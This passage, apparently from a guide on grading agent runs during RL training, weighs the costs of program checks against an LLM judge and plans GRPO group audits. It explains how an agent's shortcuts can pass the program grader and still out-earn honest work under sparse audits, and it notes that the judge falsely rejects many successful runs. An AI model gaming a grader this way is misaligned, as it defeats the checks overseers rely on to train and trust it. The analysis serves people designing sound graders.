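At the *AgentHorizon* price of $0.40 per verdict, grading every run with GPT-5.5 as an agentic judge would cost about $20,700. The smallest GPT-5.6 model could read every run for about $2,600, but for most of these tasks a debugged program is likely to be more accurate and costs almost nothing per run. The team therefore uses programs for the 46,080 runs with checkable files and spends about $2,070 on the agentic judge for the 5,120 layout runs. It spends another $2,070 to have the same judge audit 5,120 of the program-graded runs for side effects. That leaves about $870, enough for about 2,100 test verdicts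 on planted faults before training starts.

The audits should cover whole GRPO groups, so that runs compared with each other face the same grader. They are meant to find shortcuts early enough for the team to add the missing checks to the program. Audits alone won't deter the agent from taking shortcuts. If the judge audits one run in nine and catches 90% of harmful shortcuts, a shortcut that always passes the program still earns an average reward of 0.9, which is more than honest work that succeeds 60% of the time.

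People have to confirm the judge's findings first. GPT-5.5 rejected 28% of the successful runs on *AgentHorizon*'s hardest items, and at that rate, about 25 audits per update would produce up to seven false alarms. If nobody has time to check the flags, the team should audit fewer runs and review every flag.
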